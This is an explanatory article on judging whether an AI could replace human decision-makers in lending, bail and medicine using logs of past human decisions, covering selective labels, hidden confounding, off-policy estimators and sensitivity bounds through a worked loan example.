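# Judging AI replacements for human decisions from records of what humans did

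## Why can an AI not be scored by replaying old human decisions?

Hospitals, courts and banks that consider handing a decision to an AI usually have years of records of their staff making the same decision. For each past case, the records contain what someone wrote down about it, what the human decided, and the outcome. An obvious test is to replay the old cases by running the AI on them, noting what it would have decided, and counting how those decisions would have turned out. Researchers call the general task off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well one policy (a way of deciding) would do, using data that a different policy produced.

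Replaying old decisions works badly in bail, medicine and credit. In these fields the decision itself affects the outcome or determines whether anyone learns it, and the people deciding often knew things they never wrote down. Replay works for a spam filter, because a message is spam whether or not anyone blocked it.

### What a log leaves out

The human policy is how people made the decisions in the log, using everything they had in front of them. The AI policy is the proposed rule, which uses only the recorded facts of a case. In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) write the human policy as π₀(X, U) and the AI policy as π(X). X is the recorded facts, and U is hidden information that influenced both the decision and the outcome but is missing from the log. Statisticians call U an unobserved confounder.

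Statisticians use potential outcomes to reason about decisions that nobody took. For a given applicant, Y(1) is what would happen with a loan, and Y(0) is what would happen without one. A log can contain only the potential outcome that matches the actual decision, a limit known as the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty of auditing automated decisions to this limit. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) points out that the notation also assumes the outcome depends on the decision and not on who or what made it. Under this assumption, whether a borrower repays would be the same if an AI approved the loan as if an officer did.

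The log often has outcomes for only one of the two possible decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this situation its name. A bail judge learns whether a defendant returns to court only after releasing them, and may have decided partly on demeanour, which no form records. A doctor learns nothing about the disease in untested patients, and may have chosen whom to test by how ill they looked. A loan officer sees repayment only on approved loans, and may have relied on interview answers that never reached the file.

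Selective labels and hidden information are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a loan officer decided using only the applicant's file and tossed a coin in borderline cases. Approved and refused applicants with the same file would then differ only by chance, so the outcomes of the approved could be used to estimate those of the refused. This requires overlap, meaning that the officer must sometimes have taken each action the AI would take in similar cases. Hidden information can make a log misleading even when it has no selective labels. Hospitals can follow patients whether or not they took statins, but *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) notes that many statin decisions depend on factors missing from the medical record.

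Bail and lending records tend to be missing outcomes for some cases, and the person whose decisions determined which ones may have known more than the algorithm will. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this combination as the standing difficulty in asking whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions.

### A lender with 1,000 identical files

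An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. A lender has 1,000 applicants whose files are identical. Half are "steady" applicants, 90% of whom would repay a loan, and half are "shaky" applicants, 50% of whom would repay. Only the loan officer, who interviews everyone, can tell the two groups apart, though imperfectly. The officer approves 80% of the steady applicants and 20% of the shaky ones.

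| | Steady | Shaky | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Officer approves | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, repay | 360 | 50 | 410 (82%) |
| Officer refuses | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Of these, would have repaid | 90 | 200 | 290 (58%) |

The log contains only the top three figures in the right-hand column: 1,000 applicants, 500 loans and 410 repayments. It doesn't show which applicants were "steady" or "shaky", and it has no outcomes for those who were refused.

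A repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 3, so lending is profitable on average when the chance of repayment is above 75%. Of the officer's 500 loans, 410 are repaid and 90 default, so together they earn 410 − (3 × 90) = 140.

An AI that sees only the files cannot tell the applicants apart, because every file looks the same. Past borrowers with that file repaid 82% of the time, which is above 75%, so the AI approves everyone. Replay applies the 82% rate to all 1,000 applicants and predicts 820 repayments, 180 defaults and a profit of 820 − 540 = 280, twice what the officer earned. In fact, 450 steady and 250 shaky borrowers would repay, so there would be 700 repayments, 300 defaults and a loss of 200.

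The whole mistake sits in the cases where the AI and the officer disagree. Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, make this visible by splitting the value of a proposed policy into two parts:

value = (average outcome where the policies agree × share of such cases) + (average outcome where they disagree × share of such cases)

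The analyst can read the agreement term directly from the log but has to guess what would have happened to fill in the disagreement term. In the loan example, the AI and the officer agree on 500 approvals, which are worth 140 by any method. Replay adds another 140 for the 500 cases where they disagree. In fact, 58% of those refused applicants would have repaid, and lending to them would have brought in 290 − (3 × 210) = −340.

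D'Amour ran into the same asymmetry as a graduate student while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. When the AI rejected a loan that the loan officers had approved, evaluation was easy because the company could check whether the borrower had defaulted. When the AI approved a loan that the officers had refused, there was no repayment data. The lender's records are therefore a decent guide to an AI that would only reject more loans, but a poor guide to one that would approve loans the officers refused, which is the only way it could expand access to credit.

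No calculation on the log can reveal this problem, because a lender without the problem could have the same log. Suppose another lender has 1,000 applicants who each have an 82% chance of repaying, and its officer learns nothing from interviews and approves half of them by tossing a coin. That officer's log can match the first one entry for entry, with identical files, 500 loans and 410 repayments. The AI really would earn about 280 at this lender, but it would lose 200 at the one with steady and shaky applicants.

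*Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) states that data alone can rarely rule out unobserved confounding. It proposes showing people pairs of cases, one treated and one untreated, and asking why the decisions differed. A lender could similarly ask a loan officer why two applicants with the same file got different decisions. An analyst who has only the log can either assume that the hidden information does not matter or report bounds, meaning a range of possible answers.

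### Predicting, agreeing and improving

People often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that an AI predicts well, that it agrees with the experts, and that outcomes would improve if it made the decisions.

The approve-everyone AI does very well on the usual test, in which some of the officer's loans are held back and the forecast of 82% matches what those borrowers did. But the test covers only people the officer had already picked. De-Arteaga and colleagues express this distinction in symbols in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). A model trained on such a log estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of the outcome given the file and given that a human selected the case, but the user wants P(Y | X), the chance given the file alone. Here these are 82% and 70%, and the break-even point of 75% lies between them.

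Even without selective labels, accurate prediction would not be enough, because predicting what happens under today's decisions does not show what a new decision would do. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so a clinician might spare them palliative radiotherapy because they seem unlikely to live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinician would be withholding it from the patients it helps most.

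Checking the model again after launch does not expose the harm, because the patients who lose their radiotherapy die sooner, as forecast, and the model still looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) finds that a model can keep distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients whether its use harms or benefits them. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the model does harm or good.

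Agreement with experts is easier to measure, and medical studies often report it. *Artificial intelligence in thoracic surgery consultations* compared a language model's recommendations with surgeons' decisions in 81 outpatient consultations and found high concordance in 56.8% of them. The concordance score doesn't show whether, in the remaining 43.2%, the model was wrong, the surgeon was wrong, or the surgeon had noticed something that was not in the notes.

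High agreement is also hard to interpret when the human has seen the AI's answer first. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary-care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians could see the list when they chose, the review treats the figure as concordance and not as an unbiased measure of accuracy.

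In the loan example, agreement with the officer does not show which AI would do better financially. The AI that approves everyone matches the officer in 500 of 1,000 cases, as would an AI that refused everyone. But the approving AI loses 200, while the refusing AI breaks even.

Whether an AI would improve outcomes depends on the potential outcomes under its policy and under the officer's. In the example, the officer's 140 comes entirely from the interviews, and no AI limited to the files could match it. The files are identical, so the AI cannot pick out the steady applicants. Since the average applicant repays only 70% of the time, its best policy is to lend to nobody and earn nothing.

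### Why more data and better models do not remove the error

Suppose the lender pools logs from many branches until it has a million applicants and 500,000 loans. The margin of error on the 82% repayment rate shrinks from about 3.4 percentage points, with the original 500 loans, to about a tenth of a point. That rate still describes only approved applicants, and the lender has learned nothing more about the refused ones. If it applies the 82% to everyone, it repeats its original mistake, and the smaller margin makes it more confident in the result.

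A more powerful model does no better, because any model gives identical outputs for identical inputs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that neither larger datasets nor more flexible algorithms resolve the gap between a model's accuracy and its value for decisions. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024), also about treatment decisions, calls such blind spots structural and says that computing power cannot remove them. Weighting some logged cases more heavily can make the approved cases resemble the refused ones, but only in their recorded characteristics.

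Recording more of what the officer knew does help. If the lender had written "steady" or "shaky" in each file, the AI could have approved the steady applicants and earned 300. But *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that in many real problems it is expensive or even impossible to record every relevant factor. More detailed files also reduce overlap. With enough detail, no two patients are alike, and *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* adds that clinicians who follow guidelines leave little variation in treatment to learn from.

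When files do differ, hidden information can distort the ranking of cases as well as the overall level of risk. Jung and colleagues construct an example in which the file holds only a defendant's age, while the judge also knows the defendant's gender. Judges demand bail from young men, the riskiest group, and release everyone else. All the released young defendants are therefore women, who seldom miss court, so the young look safer than the old in the records. Young defendants are riskier overall, but an AI trained on the released defendants would learn to release the young and demand bail from the old.

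Jung and colleagues regard this as an extreme case and argue that in practice a model's risk rankings are more reliable than its risk levels. If a model understates everybody's risk by the same factor, a rule to detain the riskiest 10% still picks the same people. This is a fair reply when the number of places is fixed in advance and the only question is who fills them. It helps less when a court wants to know how many defendants will miss their hearings under a new rule, or when a lender is deciding how many loans to make, because both depend on the level of risk.

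### When the error runs against the AI

So far, the officer's private knowledge has improved the lending decisions, and ignoring it has made the AI look better than it is. But people can also misread hidden information. Suppose the officer sees the same 1,000 applicants but mistakes smooth talk for reliability, approving 20% of the steady applicants and 80% of the shaky ones. The officer again makes 500 loans, but this time 290 borrowers (58%) repay and the lender loses 340.

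Replay applies the 58% to everyone and predicts that approving all 1,000 applicants would lose 680, twice the officer's loss. The applicants are the same, so approving all of them would still lose 200. A lender that trusted the replay would keep the officer because the AI appears to lose 340 more, when it would have lost 140 less.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who receive algorithmic recommendations and may override them. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, at the same overall release rate, and that nearly 70% would have done better to flip a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. Both kinds of judge sat in the same courts, so replaying their pooled records could understate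 the risk of the defendants whom one judge detained and overstate it for those whom a colleague detained.

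## What do the standard estimates assume, and how far off can they be?

Multiplying an 82% repayment rate by 1,000 applicants is the crudest form of off-policy evaluation. Statisticians have developed several more careful estimators, but on the log of the lender with 1,000 identical files, all of them predict that approving everyone would earn 280, when it would lose 200.

### Modelling outcomes and weighting cases

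X is again the recorded facts of a case, A is the action the human took, and R is the reward, a number that scores the outcome. In the loan example, R is 1 for a repaid loan, −3 for a default and 0 for a refusal. π(a|x) is the probability that the AI takes action a in a case with record x, and μ(a|x) is the share of cases with that record in which the humans took action a. V(π), the value of the AI policy, is the average reward per case if the AI made every decision.

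Outcome modelling, also called the direct method, starts with a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the reward from the record and the action. The analyst runs the AI on all n logged cases and averages the predictions for the actions it picks:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a)

For the lender, the predicted reward of an approval is the average reward on past loans, 0.82 − (3 × 0.18) = 0.28, so the predicted total for 1,000 approvals is 280. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that analysts usually fit r̂ without considering the policy they want to evaluate. The model may then be accurate where people often acted and inaccurate where the AI would act differently.

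Importance weighting needs no outcome model. It uses the logged cases in which the human did what the AI would do, and counts each one more heavily the rarer that action was:

V(π) = E[π(A|X)/μ(A|X) · R]

Here E is the average over logged cases. The approve-everyone AI has π = 1 for approval, and the officer approved half of the files, so μ = 0.5. Each approved case gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each refused case a weight of 0. The 500 loans earned 140, so the weighted total is 280. In effect, every approved borrower also stands in for one refused applicant with the same file.

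The weight of 2 is wrong for every borrower, because nobody had a 50% chance of approval. Steady applicants had an 80% chance and should get a weight of 1.25, while shaky ones had a 20% chance and should get a weight of 5. The steady borrowers' loans earned 240, which becomes 300, and the shaky borrowers' loans lost 100, which becomes a loss of 500. The total is −200, which is the true answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that such errors arise because the analyst divides by the probability of the action given the record alone, while the human also acted on the hidden information.

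Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. If wᵢ is the weight of case i and Rᵢ is its reward, the estimate is Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ. The lender's weights add up to 1,000, the number of cases, so the estimate stays the same. The difference matters when a few cases have very large weights, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of rewards in the log. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that, without this step, estimates for a sepsis treatment policy were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. The weighted version is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the log grows.

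### Doubly robust estimation and fitted Q-evaluation

Doubly robust estimation starts from the outcome model and uses importance weights to correct it:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [r̂(xᵢ, π) + π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/μ̂(aᵢ|xᵢ) · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

The term r̂(xᵢ, π) is the predicted reward under the AI's decision, rᵢ is the logged reward, and μ̂ is the analyst's estimate of μ. Suppose the lender's outcome model overestimates rewards, predicting 0.50 per loan. The first term is then 500. For the officer's 500 loans, the model predicts a total of 250, but the lender earned 140, which is 110 less. With weights of 2, the correction is −220, which brings the estimate back to 280.

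Suppose the outcome model correctly predicts 0.28, but the lender wrongly believes the officer approves only 25% of applicants. The weights become 4, and plain importance weighting gives 560. The doubly robust estimate is still 280, because there is no shortfall for the weights to multiply. If the lender makes both mistakes, the doubly robust estimate is 500 − 440 = 60.

Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is the average, over the actions the AI would take, of

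(1 − μ/μ̂) × (r̂ − r\*)

where r\* is the true expected reward. One factor is the error in the model of the human policy, and the other is the error in the outcome model. The bias disappears if either is zero. If μ/μ̂ is off by 10% and the predicted reward by 0.10, the estimate is off by only 0.01.

Fitted Q-evaluation extends outcome modelling to cases that involve a series of decisions. It learns a value function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect if someone takes action a in state s (the record so far) and the AI makes every decision after that. The analyst repeatedly fits Q to the target

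r + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the AI would take there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The policy stays fixed throughout, so the method scores a policy and does not look for a better one.

Suppose the lender offers a second loan to everyone who repays the first, and that loan is also worth 0.28. With no discounting, the first approval is worth 0.28 + (0.82 × 0.28), or about 0.51. With only one decision there is no next state, so fitted Q-evaluation is the same as outcome modelling. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) favours fitted Q-evaluation for policies that differ greatly from what clinicians did, because it uses no importance weights. But the method fills gaps in the log with predictions, and errors in those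 predictions can build up over many steps.

### Which assumptions a log can test

All of these methods assume that there is no hidden information, meaning that nothing outside the record links the action to the reward. Dudík and colleagues build this in by writing the probability of each logged case as a product of three parts: how often the record occurs, how often the past policy took that action given the record, and how the reward depends on the record and the action. Many of their examples come from online advertising and web search, where software chooses what to show. An ad server that acts only on recorded data uses no hidden information, and its owner can log the exact probability of each choice. Loan officers and doctors may act on impressions they never record, and the probabilities of their choices are not logged. No one can tell from a log alone whether it is complete, so Gottesman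 and colleagues leave that judgment to people who know the field.

Overlap requires that μ(a|x) is above zero wherever π(a|x) is. An analyst can check this by counting, at least for common kinds of file, but the count covers only recorded facts. Suppose the officer had approved 80% of steady applicants and no shaky ones. The log would show approvals for 40% of identical files, which looks like ample overlap, but none of those approved would be shaky.

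Importance weighting and doubly robust estimation also use a model of the human policy. The log is a good test of this model because it records a decision in every case. If the model gives a group of applicants a 30% chance of approval, officers should have approved about 30% of them. The lender's model passes, since it predicts 50% and the officer approved 50%. The outcome model also passes, though the lender can check it only on approved loans. The lender's estimate can therefore be wrong by 480 even when both models pass every available test.

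### How large is the error for one decision?

For a single decision, the error has a simple formula. Among applicants with file x, let m₁(x) be the repayment rate of those the officer approved, m₀(x) the rate that the refused applicants would have had, and q(x) the share refused. The repayment rate for everyone with that file is

m(x) = (1 − q(x)) · m₁(x) + q(x) · m₀(x) = m₁(x) + q(x) · [m₀(x) − m₁(x)]

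Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, use the same identity and call the gap in square brackets δ(x). The standard estimates use m₁(x) in place of m(x), so their error is

m₁(x) − m(x) = q(x) · [m₁(x) − m₀(x)]

For the lender, this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.58) = 0.12, the difference between 82% and 70%. A default instead of a repayment costs the lender 4, so the error over 1,000 applicants is 0.12 × 4 × 1,000 = 480.

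The log gives m₁ and q but not m₀. Assuming no hidden information means setting m₀ equal to m₁ for every file. The formula includes the share refused but not the number of cases. If the officer had turned away only 5% of applicants, the same 24-point gap would have shifted the repayment rate by 1.2 points. If an AI approves only some kinds of file, only the errors for those files count.

Rawat simulates a similar error in a maintenance problem. Each period, an engine has a hidden grade that sets its chance of wearing out at either 30% or 70%, and past operators were three times as likely to keep running it when the chance was 70%. In the log, engines therefore wear out after 60% of decisions to keep them running, but the true rate under a rule that ignores the grade is 50%. As a result, the analyst values a rule that ignores the grade at 4.74 instead of 5.34, about 11% too low. The error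 remained after averaging over 20 simulated logs of 2,000 engine histories each, but it almost disappeared when the grade was recorded.

### Too few matching cases

The estimates can also fail when the record is complete. If officers approved only 2% of applicants with a certain file and the AI would approve all of them, each applicant the officers approved gets a weight of 50, so one unlucky default counts as 50 defaults.

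Analysts measure this problem with the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative as the weighted ones:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The lender's 500 weights of 2 give 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. In medical records the figure can be tiny. For a stroke policy in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), it was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients. Gottesman and colleagues instead counted the patients with non-zero weight and found 25 out of 3,855. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167. The few patients who match are also unusual. In Gottesman's study, one weighted estimate ranked never treating anyone above every other policy, because the patients who had gone untreated throughout were less ill.

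Some analysts cap the largest weights. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) does this, then repeats its analysis without the cap. Capping makes an estimate steadier, but it gives too little weight to the cases in which people rarely did what the AI would do.

A large effective sample size doesn't show that the estimate is right. The lender's incorrect weights of 2 give an effective sample size of 500, while the correct weights of 1.25 and 5 give only 320, so the hidden information made the log look more informative than it was.

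### Misjudging how people decided

Small errors in the model of the human policy can cause large errors in the weights. If people took an action 8% of the time and the model's estimate is 2%, the estimate is off by only 6 percentage points, but the weight is 50 instead of 12.5.

In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that in a simulated navigation task with 15 steps, average errors as small as 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could put the estimated value off by more than 50%. They then modelled doctors' treatment of sepsis. For the sickest patients, a neural network's probabilities were about twice as far from the benchmark as those of a simple method that looks up similar patients. The benchmark also came from looking up similar patients, which may have favoured the simple method. But the simple method also did better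 in a fairer test, in which the researchers used one group of patients' records to estimate the value of the treatment given to another group, then compared the estimate with what really happened. Its mean squared error was 2.48, compared with 4.04 for the neural network. Under doubly robust estimation, the choice between the two methods made almost no difference.

A larger benchmark in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) also supports this. It compared six estimators on five datasets, for policies that treat a fixed share of people, chosen by highest score. Given the exact probabilities behind the logged decisions, importance weighting was more than 10% off in 6.3% of test settings. With estimated probabilities, it was that far off in 37% to 63% of settings, depending on the model. Doubly robust estimates hardly changed. The simulated decision-makers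 followed a rule that was hard to learn, so the errors might be smaller when people decide in simpler ways. But the simulated decision-makers used only recorded information, which makes the benchmark easier than most logs of human decisions.

Li also tested whether the effective sample size can warn of failure. With exact treatment probabilities, it ranked a failing setting as riskier than a sound one 85% of the time. When Li assumed that everybody had the same chance of treatment, this fell to 5%, meaning it almost always ranked the sound setting as riskier. It was also weak at showing which of several policies to trust on a single log, which is all most organisations have.

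Evaluating a policy on the same cases that trained it also makes the policy look better than it is. In Li's tests, training and evaluating on separate cases cut this bias by 58% to 92%, but the result then applies to the training procedure rather than the exact policy the organisation would deploy.

### What doubly robust estimation protects against

No estimator is best in every case. Dudík and colleagues tested three estimators on nine datasets where they knew the right answer and the exact probability of each logged action. Outcome modelling was badly biased because they used a simple linear model that fitted poorly. Li used a more flexible model, also on datasets with known answers, and found typical errors of about 3% for outcome modelling and doubly robust estimation and 6% for importance weighting. When Li weakened the outcome model on one of those datasets, outcome modelling became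 less accurate than importance weighting, while doubly robust estimation lost much less accuracy. Doubly robust estimation is therefore a sensible default when an analyst does not know which model to trust.

Its protection applies to the average over many logs, so any one estimate can still be far off. Rawat simulated a programme of home visits to families, with 500 logged histories of 16 decisions each, and deliberately used wrong models. The typical error below is the root mean squared error over 500 repetitions.

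| Method | Outcome model | Model of past decisions | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | right | right | −0.03 | 0.76 |
| Doubly robust | wrong | right | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Doubly robust | right | wrong | 0.08 | 6.42 |
| Doubly robust | wrong | wrong | 1.71 | 7.86 |
| Outcome modelling | wrong | not used | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Importance weighting | not used | wrong | 79.12 | 86.68 |

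When the model of past decisions was wrong, the doubly robust estimates were still about right on average, but their typical error was eight times as large as before. When the outcome model was wrong too, the method did far worse than outcome modelling alone.

Hidden information makes both models wrong at once. The lender's outcome model is accurate for approved borrowers but not for applicants in general, who would bring in −0.20 each rather than 0.28. Its model of the officer correctly predicts how often applicants with a given file are approved, but gives the wrong probability for every individual applicant. Normally, if one model is wrong, the other can correct the estimate, but here both are wrong because they rely on the same incomplete file. Rawat discusses orthogonal scores, a family of techniques that reduce the effect of errors in fitting the two models, and notes that they do not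 by themselves remove hidden confounding.

Comparing estimators does not reveal the problem either. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* checks whether a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q-evaluation agree to within 0.02, which can expose a badly fitted model or unstable weights. The lender's estimates would pass this check because both methods give 280.

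## What can be said without assuming the record is complete?

The standard estimates fill in the missing outcomes with a single guess. An analyst can instead report bounds, starting with the widest range consistent with the log and narrowing it by adding assumptions.

### Worst-case bounds

The widest bounds come from assuming nothing about the missing outcomes. In the loan example, the AI would approve the 500 applicants whom the officer refused. Replacing the officer would change the lender's profit by between −1,500, if they all defaulted, and +500, if they all repaid. The true change of −340 lies inside this range, but so does the +140 that replay predicts.

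The officer approved half the applicants, and 82% of those repaid, so the repayment rate for all applicants lies between 41% (if none of the refused would repay) and 91% (if all of them would). The width of that range, 50 points, is the share of applicants the officer refused, so more cases would not narrow it. Guerdan and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation where decision-makers selected half of the whole population but 65% of a group that made up only 8% of it. The bounds were tighter for the smaller group than for the whole population.

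Worst-case bounds can still show that the AI does better than the officer when it seldom approves people the officer refused. Suppose a lender has more varied files, and the AI would turn down 50 of the officer's loans and make 20 that the officer refused. Of the 50 loans, 30 defaulted and 20 were repaid, so turning them down would have saved 90 and cost 20, a gain of 70. The 20 new loans would bring in between −60 and +20. The AI's decisions would therefore be worth at least 10 more than the officer's, whatever the officer knew.

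### Comparing two policies directly

The comparison is uncertain only because of cases where the two policies disagree. When they make the same decision, the outcome is the same under both, even if nobody knows what it is. An analyst who works out a range for each policy separately and then subtracts one from the other brings the uncertainty about those shared outcomes back into the comparison.

At another lender, an officer approved 500 of 1,000 applicants, and 410 of those 500 repaid. The AI would approve the same 500 and also 100 of those the officer refused. The lender wants to compare how often the officer and the AI are right, counting a refusal as right if the applicant would have defaulted. The officer was right about 410 approvals and between 0 and 500 refusals, so the total is between 410 and 910. The AI's total has the same range. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that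 the AI could be right in anywhere from 500 fewer cases than the officer to 500 more.

That calculation allows the 400 applicants whom both would refuse to be defaulters when it scores the AI and good borrowers when it scores the officer. They cannot be both. The direct comparison is

accuracy of AI − accuracy of officer = share of cases where only the AI is right − share where only the officer is right

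The 400 cases that both policies refuse cancel out, so the difference is between −100 and +100 cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the improvement from this direct method grows with the uncertainty about cases that both policies refuse. The method gives no improvement for measures that ignore refusals, such as the share of approved applicants who repay. It gives none for the original lender's profit either, because a refusal always earns zero.

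Guerdan and colleagues then applied the method to a programme that gives extra care to high-risk patients. They used a synthetic version of a hospital dataset, with about 48,000 records that preserve the original's averages and correlations. Doctors had decided whom to enrol after seeing an algorithm's risk score and meeting the patient. The proposed policy would use predicted medical costs alone. The researchers compared how often each policy was right about the patients it left out.

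The direct range showed the algorithm doing worse than the doctors in every group except White patients under 65. Subtracting separate ranges gave an inconclusive result for every group except patients aged 65 and over. The direct range also showed that the algorithm would do worse overall if missing a patient who needed the programme was counted as ten times as bad as enrolling one who did not.

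This is a good demonstration of the method but weak evidence about the programme. Doctors had enrolled only about 1% of patients, which would have made the ranges too wide to use, so the researchers kept all 452 enrolled patients and drew 2,000 others at random. This raised the enrolment rate to about 18%. They also assumed that hidden information changed a patient's odds of enrolment by a factor of no more than 1.2, but what a doctor learns from meeting a patient might well change the odds by more.

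### Limiting the influence of hidden information

The factor of 1.2 is a value of the sensitivity parameter Λ (lambda), which caps how far hidden information may shift the odds of a decision. It belongs to the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Let e(x) be the share of people with record x whom the officer approves, and e(x, u) the chance of approval for someone with record x and hidden information u. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, write the assumption as

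1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, hidden information made no difference to the decision, and the standard estimates apply. In the loan example, the officer approved half of the identical files, so the odds of approval given the file are 1 to 1. Steady applicants had an 80% chance of approval, or odds of 4 to 1, and shaky ones had odds of 1 to 4, so the true value of Λ is 4.

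A limit on the odds also limits the missing outcomes. Importance weighting treats each approved borrower as standing in for one refused applicant with the same file. When Λ is 4, each borrower may stand in for as few as a quarter of an applicant or as many as four. At worst, the 90 borrowers who defaulted represent 360 of the 500 refused applicants, and those who repaid represent the other 140, which gives a repayment rate of 28%. At best, the defaulters represent only 22.5 refused applicants, and the rate is 95.5%. In general, if a share p of approved applicants repay, the rate for refused applicants lies between

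max{p/Λ, 1 − Λ(1 − p)} and min{Λp, 1 − (1 − p)/Λ}

| Λ | Repayment rate of the refused | Change in profit if the AI replaces the officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | +140 |
| 1.2 | 78.4% to 85% | +68 to +200 |
| 1.39 | 75% to 87% | 0 to +241 |
| 2 | 64% to 91% | −220 to +320 |
| 4 | 28% to 95.5% | −940 to +410 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −1,500 to +500 |

Lending to the refused applicants is profitable only if more than 75% of them would repay. Once Λ passes about 1.39, the lender can no longer rule out a loss, so the case for the AI fails. A Λ of 1.39 is a small amount of hidden influence. It would mean some applicants had a 58% chance of approval and others with the same file had 42%.

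A limit that is too low can be worse than no limit. An analyst who chose a Λ of 2 would report a change of between −220 and +320, which excludes the true figure of −340. At the correct value of 4, the range includes the true figure, but its worst case of −940 is far too pessimistic. It assumes that the officer's information was as closely tied to repayment as the limit permits, when it was only an imperfect guide to who would repay.

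### The E-value

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, measures how strongly hidden information would have to be linked to both the decision and the outcome to explain away a result. It is most common in medical research, where the log often has outcomes for treated and untreated patients alike. If one group has RR times the other's risk after adjustment for everything on record, where RR is above 1, then

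E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose untreated patients die twice as often as treated patients with similar records. A hidden factor such as frailty could explain the whole difference if it were about 3.4 times as common among the untreated and multiplied the risk of death by about 3.4. This number, 2 + √2 before rounding, is called the E-value. If one of the two associations is weaker, the other has to be stronger.

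The lender has no outcomes for refused applicants, but it can use the same reasoning to work out how strong a hidden trait would have to be to make the new loans lose money. Approved borrowers default 18% of the time, and lending breaks even at a default rate of 25%, which is 1.39 times as high. Putting 1.39 into the formula gives about 2.1. A hidden trait could therefore overturn the case for the AI if it was at least 2.1 times as common among the refused and multiplied the default rate by at least 2.1. Shakiness is well above both thresholds, since it is four times as common among the refused and multiplies the default rate by five.

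The threshold of 2.1 is higher than the Λ of 1.39 because the Λ calculation allows the officer's information to reveal exactly who would default, while the E-value assumes that this information is linked equally strongly to the officer's decision and to default.

Anyone can calculate an E-value from a published risk ratio, so E-values are easy to report and easy to misuse. A large E-value means that only hidden information strongly linked to both the treatment and the outcome could explain away the result, but it doesn't show whether such information exists. A doctor's impression that a patient is dying, for example, could easily be linked to both treatment and death by risk ratios above 3.4.

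### How to choose Λ, and whether anyone can

Analysts often choose Λ by comparing hidden information with recorded information. In the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, the analyst leaves out each recorded variable in turn and measures how much people's estimated odds of treatment change. If leaving out income changes some applicants' estimated odds of approval by a factor of 1.5, a hidden variable as influential as income would correspond to a Λ of about 1.5.

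Jin and colleagues used a different benchmark for a job-training programme with 9,223 applicants. A lottery decided who was eligible, but about 23% of people did not follow their assignment, so motivation or childcare problems could have influenced who took part. The lottery still provided bounds on the effect of training. The researchers raised Λ until the resulting lower bounds were no higher than the lottery's for 80% of people. This gave a Λ of 2.5 when they compared the effects of training and 4.5 when they compared earnings with and without it separately. These values do not measure how much people's hidden circumstances influenced their choices, because a lottery's bounds can be wide just from many people ignoring their assignment.

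No one can test the chosen value of Λ. An officer who interviews applicants and one who tosses a coin can produce the same log, although Λ is 4 at the first lender and 1 at the second. Comparison with recorded variables assumes that hidden information matters no more than recorded information, but an interview may matter more than the whole file. If all of a lender's files are identical, the comparison is impossible.

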